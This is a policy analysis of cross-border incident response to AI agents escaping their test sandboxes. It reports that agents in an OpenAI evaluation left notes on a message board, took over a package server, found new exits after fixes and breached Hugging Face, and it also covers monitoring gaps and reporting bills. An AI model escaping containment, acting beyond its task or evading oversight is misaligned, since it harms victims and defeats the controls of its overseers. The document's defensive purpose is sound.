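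Giving CISA the lead on agent-caused incidents today would add a new job to an agency that is struggling to staff its existing ones. Restoring its old headcount might not be enough, since Axios notes that some experts doubted how well it protected critical infrastructure even before the cuts. CISA could still take on the role later, because the government can hire people, and a few specialists in model behaviour would cost much less than the hundreds of general staff the agency needs.

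CISA's losses result from American decisions and are poor evidence about response teams elsewhere. The UK's NCSC has at least studied AI agents. It joined CISA, the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada and New Zealand in publishing *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, which CISA (2026) announced in May. But the guidance is for organisations that want to use agents safely, and it doesn't show that the NCSC can investigate an agent that has escaped.

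### Guidance for the people who respond

The most relevant American guidance is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST, NSA and CISA published in October, three months after the attack on Hugging Face. It is for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. NIST's contribution came from CAISI, which had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The government now prefers "super intelligence" to "AI", so the new name does not mean that the guidance covers only distant future systems.

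Its most useful idea is the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits on its task or undermine human oversight. The agencies identify a control incident by its source, an AI system, and a cybersecurity incident by its target, a computer system or its data, so an event can be both, as the attack on Hugging Face was. An agent making unauthorized financial transactions would be only a control incident. Hijacking an agent with hidden instructions would not primarily be a control incident, because the agencies would count the agent's actions as instructed.

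By this definition, agents committed a control incident inside OpenAI in June when they took over the package server, about two weeks before they broke into Hugging Face's production systems in July. NSA's press release describes control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts" (NSA, 2026), but under the guidance an incident may or may not affect an outsider. The guidance's broader definition is better because internal incidents gave OpenAI its clearest warnings before the July attack.

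Several of the ten practices directly address mistakes OpenAI made. The agencies recommend discarding infrastructure after one use, which would have left agents fewer places to store notes for their successors. They want agents to reach the network only through a monitored gateway and, where possible, to visit only approved addresses. They also tell operators to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit flaws, and to verify and strengthen containment before resuming an agent's activity. A stricter containment check on 7 July might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

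*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agencies also want company executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart, and to know the risks before they decide. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response at OpenAI did not understand what the message board meant, so involving more senior people would have helped only if somebody had first explained the board to them.

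Notifying the government is the ninth of the guidance's ten practices, all of which are voluntary. The guidance is written for companies. A response team that takes a developer's call can use it for a shared vocabulary and a fair idea of what to ask, but still needs its own plan for acting on the answers.

Japan's AI Safety Institute argues in its guide that older frameworks such as NIST's do not adequately deal with decisions nobody can observe or abnormal behaviour nobody can control. An organisation that cannot tell how far a problem extends may respond by shutting everything down. The institute therefore wants organisations to judge their AI systems by how well they can see what a system is doing and how well they can contain it. OpenAI's stray version of the research model, found on 29 July, is a small example of poor visibility, because staff did not know it was running and so could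 not stop it.

The guide is intended partly for incident response teams, but according to the institute's summary, it is not a list of best practices. It is more useful for designing a system than for containing an agent during an incident. The American guidance is more practical, though it focuses on developers and testers. Neither is written mainly for an outside victim like Hugging Face, which can still get most of what it needs from the ordinary NIST guidance.

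### The case for ordinary security

Some people would argue that responders already have most of the skills they need. OpenAI's own report partly supports this view. It concludes that groups of attacking agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", and that decades-old measures such as limited access, separate networks and strong authentication remain as important as ever.

A competent security engineer could have found the weaknesses behind these incidents without knowing how a language model works. Anthropic's models reached real companies because of an open internet connection. OpenAI gave many of its agents the same credential for the package server. At Hugging Face, agents used passwords that people had left exposed on the web. The GAO describes a similar case from February, in which an attacker with little skill used commercial AI services and stolen credentials to break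 into devices with weak passwords and no second login step.

Even the failed repair of 6 July fits this view. OpenAI's staff had blocked the routes they knew about but left the package server connected. On 20 July they denied all outbound access, and then they removed the server. Disconnecting systems is a long-established way to contain an incident, and the staff could have done it two weeks earlier.

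On the same view, companies should hire established incident response firms. Johnson reports that critics think Anthropic and OpenAI depend too much on a few little-known nonprofits and research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research. The criticism is fair where a company uses such a group in place of forensic specialists. But OpenAI also hired CrowdStrike, which helped validate its key findings and advise on its defences, while METR and Redwood studied how the agents had behaved.

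Ordinary security measures are probably enough for the affected organisation. Its staff need to fix the vulnerability, replace the credentials and rebuild the affected systems, whether the intruder was a person or an agent. A national response team with enough staff can already help with that.

The argument is weaker for the originating organisation. Complete isolation works in a test, but customers buy agents that can use the internet. An agent that books travel has to visit airlines' websites, and nobody writing firewall rules can predict which airline's database it will try to break into, so the developer has to know how the model behaves when it can't complete a task.

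Agents also do too much for people to watch. Johnson reports that many AI company researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress that there is so much data that developers now rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor and restrain the models they test. The October guidance warns against relying on AI alone for this. Response teams that want to check a developer's monitoring will need people who know how AI monitors fail.

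OpenAI calculates that the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In July, the alert that led OpenAI to discover the attack came six days after the attack ended. However, OpenAI's ordinary tools had raised two alarms before the attack, and staff continued running tests after each one. Under the company's new rules, staff who receive one of the most serious alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

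## Precedents from earlier incidents and handling across borders

To stop an agent at its source, a response team has to reach the organisation that runs it, which may be in another country. Response teams have little experience of doing this for AI agents, but they have decades of experience with harmful software that spreads across borders, including some that was never meant to cause damage.

### The Morris worm

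On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself between computers without human help. *The Morris Worm* reports that a friend told a reporter it was a harmless experiment that spread because of a programming error. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) cites press accounts of about 6,000 infected computers, though a Harvard researcher thought 1,000 to 3,000 more likely. The worm altered no files, but it slowed computers so badly that many were useless.

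People at the infected sites did not know whom to tell. Many sites disconnected from the network to protect themselves, which also cut them off from the fixes that programmers at Berkeley were posting there. Morris and a friend at Harvard tried to help by sending an anonymous message on how to stop the worm. The message took 26 hours to reach the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), according to the National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988). By then MIT's researchers had reverse-engineered the worm themselves.

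The center, part of the NSA, brought together more than 75 researchers and officials on 8 November. They recommended a coordination center to take reports and hand out solutions, and a response team of specialists who could assemble quickly. They also wanted a way to check where a repair came from, because several had circulated during the emergency and nobody could tell which to trust.

Within days the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, set up the first Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University, with five staff and more than 100 outside specialists on call. GAO wrote that "CERT has no authority, although it can make recommendations." Most national response teams are still in much the same position with private companies.

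The profession therefore began with an accident, which weakens the argument that response teams exist only to deal with malicious attackers. But Morris did intend his worm to enter other people's computers, whereas nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended the unauthorised access in its case. A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and in 1991 an appeals court upheld the verdict because prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access, not the damage.

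The technical response is a weaker precedent. The worm left a copy of itself on the machines it infected, so researchers at Berkeley and MIT could study it, and they largely defeated it within two days with little government help. The models that attacked Hugging Face stayed on OpenAI's computers, so outside researchers could not have inspected them directly.

### Conficker

The Conficker worm infected millions of Windows computers from November 2008. Every day it used a formula to generate 250 internet domain names, which the infected machines tried to contact for new instructions. The worm's author needed to register only one of those names to take control of the machines.

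Researchers worked out the formula, and a group of companies and volunteers began registering or blocking the names first. They became the Conficker Working Group, whose members included Microsoft, antivirus companies and the registries that manage endings such as .com. According to the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, a new version of the worm was due to start generating 50,000 names a day on 1 April 2009, under 116 endings, most of which belonged to individual countries. The working group had less than three weeks to persuade registries in more than 100 countries to cooperate.

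Most of the registries agreed. ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system, waived its fees and contacted the registries, though one accused it of making threats. Others wanted a court order before blocking a name that someone already owned. China's registry agreed quickly after a public holiday, but sharing data between China and the United States caused conflict.

The group kept the author from using most of the infected machines, but in March it failed to register a few names in time, which helped the author move some machines to the new version. The cleanup went much worse. At least five million computers were still infected when the study was written, and some members called this part of the work a complete failure. The study relies on interviews with 15 members, who had reason to think well of their own work, so their accounts of failure are probably more reliable than their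 claims of success.

The US government paid for some of the technical analysis but otherwise did little. One member described its part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". Members passed warnings to officials they happened to know, and several agencies took information without sharing any in return. The study recommends an official channel for early warnings, and two or three paid staff to support the volunteers, many of whom had full-time jobs and were exhausted. No interviewee wanted a permanent organisation to manage every threat, because the next threat would be different.

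Conficker is good evidence that private companies can lead a response across borders, as OpenAI and Hugging Face largely did in July 2026. But the group that responded to Conficker knew whom to call because each country's domain ending has a registry, and there is no comparable list of the organisations that run AI agents. Even for the registries, ICANN found that it lacked some proper security contacts, and it started to collect them.

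The failed clean-up is a better argument for national response teams. The group reached internet providers through personal acquaintances, so it missed many of them. National teams routinely contact the owners of infected computers, so they would have been a sensible choice to warn the owners of the systems that ran Claude's malicious package.

### WannaCry

On 12 May 2017 a worm called WannaCry began encrypting files and demanding a ransom. Within days it had hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Microsoft had released a patch for the Windows flaw it exploited two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

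National teams in Spain, Britain and the United States published warnings on the first day of the WannaCry attack. The EU's response teams shared information through a new network, which was handling its first real emergency. But a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, did more than any of them to stop the worm. He registered an unused domain name he had found in its code, hoping to track infections. The worm turned out to stop spreading when that domain was active.

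The WannaCry worm disrupted about a third of the National Health Service's hospital trusts in England. Britain's National Audit Office later found that the health department had a plan for a cyberattack but had not tested it locally. It was unclear at first who should lead the response, and some organisations reported the attack to the local police. Many had lost or switched off their email, so staff shared information by telephone and WhatsApp. Sites that disconnected from the network during the 1988 Morris worm had also lost email.

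National teams warned people about WannaCry months before Britain and the United States publicly blamed North Korea for it. They can therefore warn people about a fast-moving incident without knowing who caused it. A victim of an AI agent needs the same kind of help, whoever is running the agent.

But WannaCry behaved the same everywhere, so one patch and one domain name worked for everyone. OpenAI's agents found a new way out after staff closed the old ones. The closest equivalent to Hutchins's domain name was stopping the test, which only OpenAI could do.

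### The CrowdStrike outage

The closest precedent for an incident with no attacker is the outage of 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers needed manual repair.

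National teams in several countries, including CISA and the UK's NCSC, responded to the CrowdStrike outage even though no attacker had caused it. In guidance issued the same day, they told people that the outage was not a cyberattack, directed them to CrowdStrike's instructions, and warned that criminals were using the confusion to send fake fixes and phishing messages.

The CrowdStrike outage is a strong precedent for helping the victims of an agent-caused incident, but a much weaker one for dealing with the organisation responsible. CrowdStrike's victims were its own customers, who noticed immediately, and the company had every reason to help them. Two of the organisations that Claude broke into had not noticed the intrusion, and they had no contract with Anthropic that named someone to call.

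CrowdStrike also investigated itself and published the cause within weeks. National teams could leave the investigation to the company because the fault was in a file that engineers could examine and correct. An agent's tendency to break into computers is harder to find and fix, so there is more reason for an outsider to check the developer's explanation.

### How response teams reach each other

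The most basic link between countries is FIRST, which response teams founded in 1990 after another worm showed how badly they coordinated. It now has hundreds of members from governments, companies and universities. Existing members have to vouch for a new team before it can join, so an analyst in Singapore can look up the German team and be fairly sure that whoever answers is trustworthy.

FIRST helps its members find and trust each other, but it does not manage incidents or give orders, so members have to persuade each other to act. A large technology company may have a team in FIRST, but a small evaluator that tests agents for other companies probably doesn't.

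The EU has a more formal system with three levels. The CSIRTs Network, which operates under NIS2, connects the national response teams with the team that serves the EU's institutions. Members exchange technical information and can help each other respond. ENISA provides the network's secretariat.

The next level is EU-CyCLONe, a network of the national officials who manage cyber crises. They are more concerned with how much disruption an incident is causing and what governments need to decide than with how the intruder got in. Ministers and ambassadors in the Council of the EU handle the political response.

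The EU's cyber blueprint, which governments adopted as a non-binding recommendation in June 2025, explains how national teams, EU networks and political leaders should work together. If an agent damaged hospital systems in France and Belgium, the two national teams would share their findings through the CSIRTs Network. If the damage looked serious enough, the network would inform EU-CyCLONe, whose members would prepare a shared account of the effects and advise political leaders.

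NIS2 defines a large-scale incident as one that a single member state cannot handle or that significantly affects at least two member states. The attack on Hugging Face probably did not qualify, since the company contained it without government help and found no tampering with the models and datasets that its users download. The CSIRTs Network can still exchange information about smaller incidents, but EU-CyCLONe would have had little to do.

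Worldwide arrangements are looser. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on voluntary norms for state behavior in cyberspace, and the General Assembly called on states to follow them. Under one norm, states should not harm another state's response teams or use their own teams for malicious activity abroad. Under another, they should respond to appropriate requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack.

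The UN has also run a directory of contact points since May 2024, and more than 100 states have joined. Each can name a diplomat and a technical expert, who may work for its national response team. The directory is useful when two governments have no other reliable way to reach each other. It lists only government contacts, so a hospital cannot use it to find an AI developer.

### An imagined case in three countries

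Suppose a small American evaluator is testing an agent on rented cloud computers. The agent escapes its sandbox and takes over a poorly protected server in Germany, which it uses to break into a Singapore hospital's network and lock staff out of the appointment system. The hospital can see only that the traffic comes from a German address.

| Who contacts whom | What should happen | What could go wrong |
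|---|---|---|
| The hospital calls Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, which runs the national response team, SingCERT | The team helps the hospital and records the German address | Probably little, because operators of Singapore's critical systems must report incidents within two hours |
| SingCERT calls its German counterpart, CERT-Bund | The German team identifies the hosting company | Probably little, because the teams can find each other through FIRST |
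| CERT-Bund calls the hosting company | The company disconnects the server and keeps a copy of its records | The company may wipe the server, or refuse to share its records without a legal order |
| CERT-Bund or SingCERT calls CISA | CISA learns that someone controlled the server from an American cloud provider's address | CISA may be too short of staff to treat one foreign hospital as urgent |
| CISA calls the cloud provider | The provider passes the warning to its customer or names the customer | The provider may refuse to name a customer voluntarily |
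| CISA calls the evaluator | The evaluator stops the agent and saves the transcript | The evaluator may not answer, and CISA cannot make it do so |

Calls between national teams are the easiest step. The chain of calls is most likely to stop at a private company, especially the evaluator, because it may be outside every team's constituency. Its staff have no reason to know anyone at CISA, and they may suspect that an unexpected call about a hospital in Singapore is a scam.

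The FBI could take over and seek a court order, but that would probably require days or longer. The EU's crisis network would not help, because the only European part of the incident is one hijacked server. Germany's team would have done its job once that server was offline.

Disconnecting the server might not end the attack either. The agent could move to another server, perhaps in Brazil, and SingCERT would have to start again with a different team. Only the evaluator can stop it for good, unless the cloud provider shuts down the computers the agent is using.

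The chain works much better in the other direction. If the evaluator notices the problem first, it can call CISA, which can call SingCERT, which can call the hospital. Nobody needs a court order, and each recipient wants to hear from the caller.

It would help if every organisation that tests or runs highly capable agents published an emergency contact and told its national team about it. This would take little effort and would let national teams reach companies that are merely hard to find, though it would not force reluctant ones to cooperate.

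### Foreign warnings about the July intrusion

At least two Asian governments published warnings about the attack on Hugging Face. On 21 July, ThaiCERT, Thailand's national response team, issued *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026). It describes how "attackers" used an AI agent to get in through a malicious dataset, and advises Hugging Face's users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity.

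ThaiCERT's notice does not mention OpenAI, which announced its role the same day. The notice cites a news website as its source, rather than Hugging Face or another response team. Its advice to users was sound whoever had caused the intrusion, but a reader would naturally have assumed at the time that criminals or spies were behind it.

Singapore's warning came later and was more thorough. IMDA's *OpenAI Agent Escaped Sandbox to Compromise Hugging Face AI Repository* (2026) is an advisory from the country's communications and media regulator, not its national response team. It mentions the break-in at Modal's customer but describes OpenAI's technical report as forthcoming, so it must have been issued between late July and 26 August.

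IMDA gives separate advice to organisations that run agents and to those that host or use models. Those running agents should treat an agent under test as untrusted software and secure anything it can reach, including package servers. They should record every command so that investigators can reconstruct an incident with thousands of steps. Hosts should tightly control any code that runs when they process a dataset, and limit the passwords stored on each machine.

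The advice in IMDA's advisory is good and closely follows what went wrong in July, but one recommendation is less convincing. IMDA wants commercial models to block large numbers of requests that contain real attack commands, yet filters of that kind had forced Hugging Face to switch to a different model for its investigation. IMDA addresses this only by telling organisations to keep their own model ready for investigations.

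Both warnings show that governments can turn a foreign incident into useful advice for local companies, but they are not evidence that response teams exchanged confidential information about it. IMDA cites only public accounts from OpenAI and Hugging Face. If teams had been sharing findings privately, ThaiCERT might have known more than a news site did, though the two companies had made the connection only the day before.

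### The Paris Call

Some governments have since promised to share warnings more systematically. On 9 November 2026, a group of states and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron. In the text, published as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories commit to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". They want rapid alerts to build on existing incident response arrangements, including those in cybersecurity.

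That wording favours using the response teams' existing contacts over building a separate system for AI. The declaration also covers "serious cyber and AI control incidents", a phrase close to the one in the American guidance of October. The signatories therefore could not easily dismiss an unintended intrusion as someone else's responsibility.

Developers also promise to have ways to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use. OpenAI was using its research model internally in July. An alert from abroad is much more useful if the company that receives it can stop the model quickly.

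The Paris Call does not say who must send an alert, who should receive it or how soon. The signatories agree only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak, and that criticism is fair at least on alerts.

More states signed after the meeting. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states and ten companies, and says others could still join. A day later, Government.nl listed nine companies and nine states, including three new ones: Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face are on both lists.

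Who did not sign matters more than the exact number of signatories. According to Stanciuc, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Germany and Singapore are also missing from both lists. So none of the three countries in the imagined hospital case had made even this loose promise. Their response teams can still call one another, but the declaration would not give any of them a new reason to answer.

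### Mistaking an accident for an attack

The most dangerous cross-border case might be one that the victim's government mistakes for an attack by a foreign state. Suppose an American company's agent breaks into a Chinese power company during a period of tension. It works quickly, uses a previously unknown flaw and collects passwords. Chinese investigators would have good reason to suspect an American intelligence agency, and their own logs would contain no obvious sign that the break-in was an accident.

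Under the UN norms, states should consider the wider context of an incident and how hard it is to establish who is responsible. This advice is sensible but voluntary, and officials who believe they are under attack may feel they cannot wait.

A call between response teams can help because it is quick and fairly low-key. An engineer can explain that a company has lost control of an agent, and pass on the addresses the agent is using, before either government makes a public statement. China's cooperation against Conficker shows that technical contacts can work between rivals, but that case was easier because the two governments faced a common threat and neither was asking the other to excuse an intrusion.

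A state that had attacked deliberately could also call it an accident, so Chinese officials would be foolish to accept such a claim without evidence. The American team could give them details to check against their own logs, such as exact times and commands. It could also tell them about any intrusions by the agent that they had not yet noticed, which would be more persuasive because a spy agency would be reluctant to give up undiscovered access.

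Most of this evidence would be in the agent's transcript. CISA could not send the transcript to China unless the company had handed it over, and the company's lawyers might object to giving a foreign government a record of how its agent broke in. The lack of a right to transcripts could therefore hinder investigators at home and also make it harder to calm a crisis abroad.

Response teams are not always seen as neutral. The UK's NCSC belongs to an intelligence agency, and CISA often publishes guidance jointly with the NSA. The UN norm against using response teams for malicious activity is meant to protect their reputation, but some governments may doubt that others follow it.

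Politics can also cut off contact between teams. FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. The UN directory is open to every member state, so it is a useful backup when teams no longer have a professional relationship. It also lists diplomats, who can confirm that their government supports the engineer's explanation. The engineer and the diplomat would both need to call early, because a government will find it much harder to accept that a company's test went wrong once it has publicly accused another government of an attack.

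## AI safety institutes and the proposals for who should lead

If a response team suspects that an AI agent is out of control, it needs to reach the people running the agent and understand what they say about the model. AI safety institutes already test developers' models and know their staff, so they are better placed to do both. But governments set up the institutes for research, and most institutes have no more power over a developer than a response team does.

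### What the institutes can do

The Commerce Department rebranded the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST, as CAISI in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The institute had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to new models before and after release. The UK institute has similar voluntary arrangements, and the two institutes jointly tested models from both companies later in 2024.

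That experience could save time in an emergency. An analyst who had watched many agents attempt hacking tests might have guessed from the Hugging Face intruder's odd choice of files that it was taking a test.

| Body | Parent organisation | Access to models | Powers over a developer | Link to a national response team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Voluntary agreements | None | Helps update CISA's incident playbooks; contributed to the joint guidance of October 2026 |
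| AI Security Institute (UK) | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Voluntary agreements | None | Ministers said in 2025 that it would draw on the NCSC's expertise |
| AI Safety Institute (Japan) | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Mainly writes guidance and develops tests | None | Its parent agency shares the handling of software flaws with JPCERT/CC, a response team |
| AI Office (EU) | European Commission | Can demand it | Can require fixes, restrict or withdraw a model in the EU, and seek fines | NIS2 has no step for informing it |

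The AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, 20 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. It can now demand documents from a developer and evaluate its model, and the Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are much closer to a right to obtain transcripts than anything a response team has, but a company that needs urgent help is unlikely to call the body that can fine it.

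No link in the last column is a plan for a live incident. The American link comes from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which told several agencies, including CAISI, to adapt CISA's playbooks to AI. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, adds that the new playbooks are supposed to have security officials consult CAISI. Japan has the most practical precedent. Since 2004 the Information-technology Promotion Agency has received reports of software flaws, and JPCERT/CC has then dealt with the makers. The two could divide the work on reports about agents in much the same way.

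The institutes also have an international network, which ten members founded in November 2024. Its members do research together, compare testing methods and have run joint tests of AI agents, but the network is not an emergency service. Egan and colleagues propose basing international cooperation on AI incidents on CISA's contacts with foreign response teams instead. That seems right, because those teams already expect urgent calls from abroad.

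### What the institutes lack

Many of July's main events fell at weekends. OpenAI discovered on a Sunday that agents controlled its package server. The break-in at Hugging Face began on a Saturday, and an alert on a Sunday led OpenAI to discover it. The UK institute's own agents went astray on a Saturday, and staff noticed on Tuesday. A research body that works office hours would have been closed during most of these events.

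CAISI could afford an emergency desk. Egan and colleagues propose a budget of $59.2 million a year, compared with the roughly $10 million that CAISI received for 2025. The proposed budget would fund 100 staff, including ten cyber experts and 20 evaluation and AI scientists, but it does not list a round-the-clock desk. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week would take at least five employees, which would cost about $1.7 million a year at the report's estimate of $342,000 per employee.

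The larger problem is that such a desk would have little to offer a victim. An institute can explain what an agent was probably trying to do, but a hospital that has lost its appointment system first needs help restoring it. Institutes do not usually do that work, and they have no list of hospital security managers to warn about the next attack.

CAISI's position is also unsettled. Nextgov/FCW reports that a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would write it into law. A proposed amendment to another bill, published by the House Science Committee (2026), would allow a study of what further authority and money "the Center", apparently CAISI, should have, and whether it should become a separate agency. CAISI would be a fragile lead authority while Congress is still discussing its powers.

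Another difficulty is that an institute can itself be the originating organisation, as the UK institute's failed test shows. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations two days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack. Two days after that, the UK institute was still running a test with open internet access. It may have considered the risk and thought its precautions were good enough, but its expertise in how agents behave did not make it the most cautious of the three organisations.

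When an institute's own test causes harm, it could avoid investigating itself by letting the response team take charge and having another country's institute read the transcripts. In the United States, CISA might have some power to enforce this, because it can issue emergency directives to federal civilian agencies. Egan and colleagues describe a 2024 directive that gave agencies two days to disconnect a flawed remote-access product. If an agent escaped from a CAISI test, CISA could probably order the Commerce Department to disconnect it, provided that the agent posed a substantial threat to the department's own security.

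The institutes have a less obvious conflict of interest when an incident involves a developer. CAISI and the UK institute see unreleased models because companies let them. If an institute publishes a harsh account of one company's incident, that company may be slower to share its next model.

### The bills and their chances

American legislators have proposed several of the possible answers to who should lead, but any of their bills that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced. Sabin (2026), in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, noted in September that AI bills had not made much progress.

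Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November. *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) predicts that they will scrutinise CISA's budget cuts and pursue limits on AI. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Democrats promised investigations and new rules at a House hearing on 2 December, while Republicans and industry groups argued that regulators should first use existing laws. Representative Eric Burlison asked how useful a rule would be if it took two or three years to write and the technology had changed by then.

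Some Republicans want legislation. In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill, according to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Smalley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that seven of the 26 founding members of a House caucus on AI safety are Republicans, although the White House firmly opposes regulating AI. A new law would need either President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto, so for now the proposals are more useful as possible designs than as predictions of what will become law.

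### Giving the response team the lead

Under the simplest rule, the national response team would lead whenever a person or an AI agent breaks into a computer system. A victim could call one number without first working out which it was. The team already has a legal mandate to handle such cases and knows how to find and warn other victims.

CISA has had a little practice at handling AI incidents. OpenAI, Microsoft and Palantir took part in its first exercise in June 2024, and Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK sent observers. A second exercise followed that September.

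A national computer emergency response team might close the case once the victim's servers were clean, without dealing with the AI model that caused the break-in. CISA also has too few staff for the work it already does.

Supporters can reply that leading a response means coordinating it. A response team asks the maker of faulty software to fix it, and could ask CAISI to examine a model in the same way. That answers the point about expertise fairly well, as long as CAISI has agreed in advance to accept such requests, but it doesn't help if the developer refuses to cooperate.

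The playbooks would also need a broader scope. CISA's incident playbook is for federal agencies that face confirmed or suspected malicious activity. Egan and colleagues want a definition that covers attacks on AI systems, the use of AI to attack, and failures that threaten critical infrastructure or national security. The Hugging Face case fits that definition only loosely, because nobody was using the agents to attack the company and a site that shares AI models may not count as critical infrastructure. Explicitly including unintended intrusions would remove the doubt.

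### Sending reports to the Commerce Department

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), proposed by Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce. Developers would have seven days from when they know or reasonably believe that reportable activity has occurred, and less time when there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. Commerce would decide which models and developers are covered.

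The bill's best feature is that developers would have to report a model that tries to get around safeguards or gain unauthorised access to systems, even if there have been no deaths or enormous losses. OpenAI staff noticed the agents' message board and forbidden internet access around 26 May, so a report would have been due by about 2 June, more than five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The seizure of the package server, discovered on 5 July, would have required another report by 12 July.

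OpenAI might have claimed the bill's exemption for behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit. But the exemption applies only if the evaluation was the sole cause of the behaviour, the model was not in production use, and the behaviour did not indicate how the model would act once deployed. The first condition would have been hard to meet, because agents had been trying to get online since early May, including during a spreadsheet task.

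Much like CIRCIA, the bill would prevent a developer's report from being used in court but let a victim sue using information obtained elsewhere, which should encourage developers to report early.

However, a report to Commerce might not reach anyone who can help the victim. If there were an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, the Secretary would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours. The Secretary could also share the report with other agencies, but nobody would have to tell CISA or the organisation that the agent attacked. If OpenAI had reported on 12 July, congressional leaders might have learned about the agents before Hugging Face did.

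CIRCIA's 24-hour forwarding rule would partly fix this once it takes effect. Congress could also add CISA and the victim to the list in Rep. Nathaniel Moran's bill. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from his office, presents the bill as a way to give the government the information it needs to act quickly, and this change would serve the same purpose.

Moran introduced the bill, H.R. 9477, on 25 June, before the attack. By late August it had two cosponsors, both Democrats, and had not come to a vote, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*.

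An older proposal would make reporting voluntary. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) suggest a confidential reporting hub at NIST in *Message Incoming*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists. The hub would cost $10 million to $25 million a year. Their model is the aviation system in which pilots report near misses to NASA, which cannot punish them. They argue that NIST is similarly trustworthy because it works closely with companies and does not enforce rules.

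They prefer NIST to CISA because they see no reason to think CISA could deal with harms such as algorithmic discrimination or AI helping someone make biological weapons. That is a good argument for AI incidents in general but a poor one for break-ins, which are CISA's speciality. They would let the hub's staff pass relevant reports to CISA.

The two proposals also conflict. Croxton and colleagues rely on developers trusting a body that cannot punish them, but Moran's bill would let Commerce issue subpoenas and impose fines of up to $2 million a day. If CAISI handled those reports, developers might become more careful about what they told its testers. Commerce could reduce this problem by assigning enforcement to a different office.

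Two other House bills address reporting. The *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (H.R. 9333, House Science Committee) would have NIST run a voluntary programme and a national database of AI flaws, in consultation with CISA. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) counts any "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident. California counts loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, so the federal wording would fit the July attack much better. The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and went to two House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

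### Letting Homeland Security shut down a model

Moran has also joined Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, in proposing the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a large developer to slow, suspend or shut down a model after a serious incident, a power that no American agency has in this form. The Secretary would act "through the Director" of CISA, so the US national response team would in effect hold the power.

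The bill applies to companies with at least $500 million a year in revenue from the technology, and generally to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records. CISA could inspect its premises, subpoena documents, and fine it up to $20 million a day for disobeying.

Lieu argues that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down a rogue model, as POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports. A developer may hesitate to switch off a profitable product, and without clear authority the government could lose time early in a disaster looking for a law that allows it to order the shutdown.

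But the bill would probably not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face. It covers incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test. A government lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents left the sandbox. The bill supports that argument by defining red-teaming as requiring a controlled environment, but it does not define "other structured testing". The same exclusion could cover Anthropic's three break-ins and the UK institute's test.

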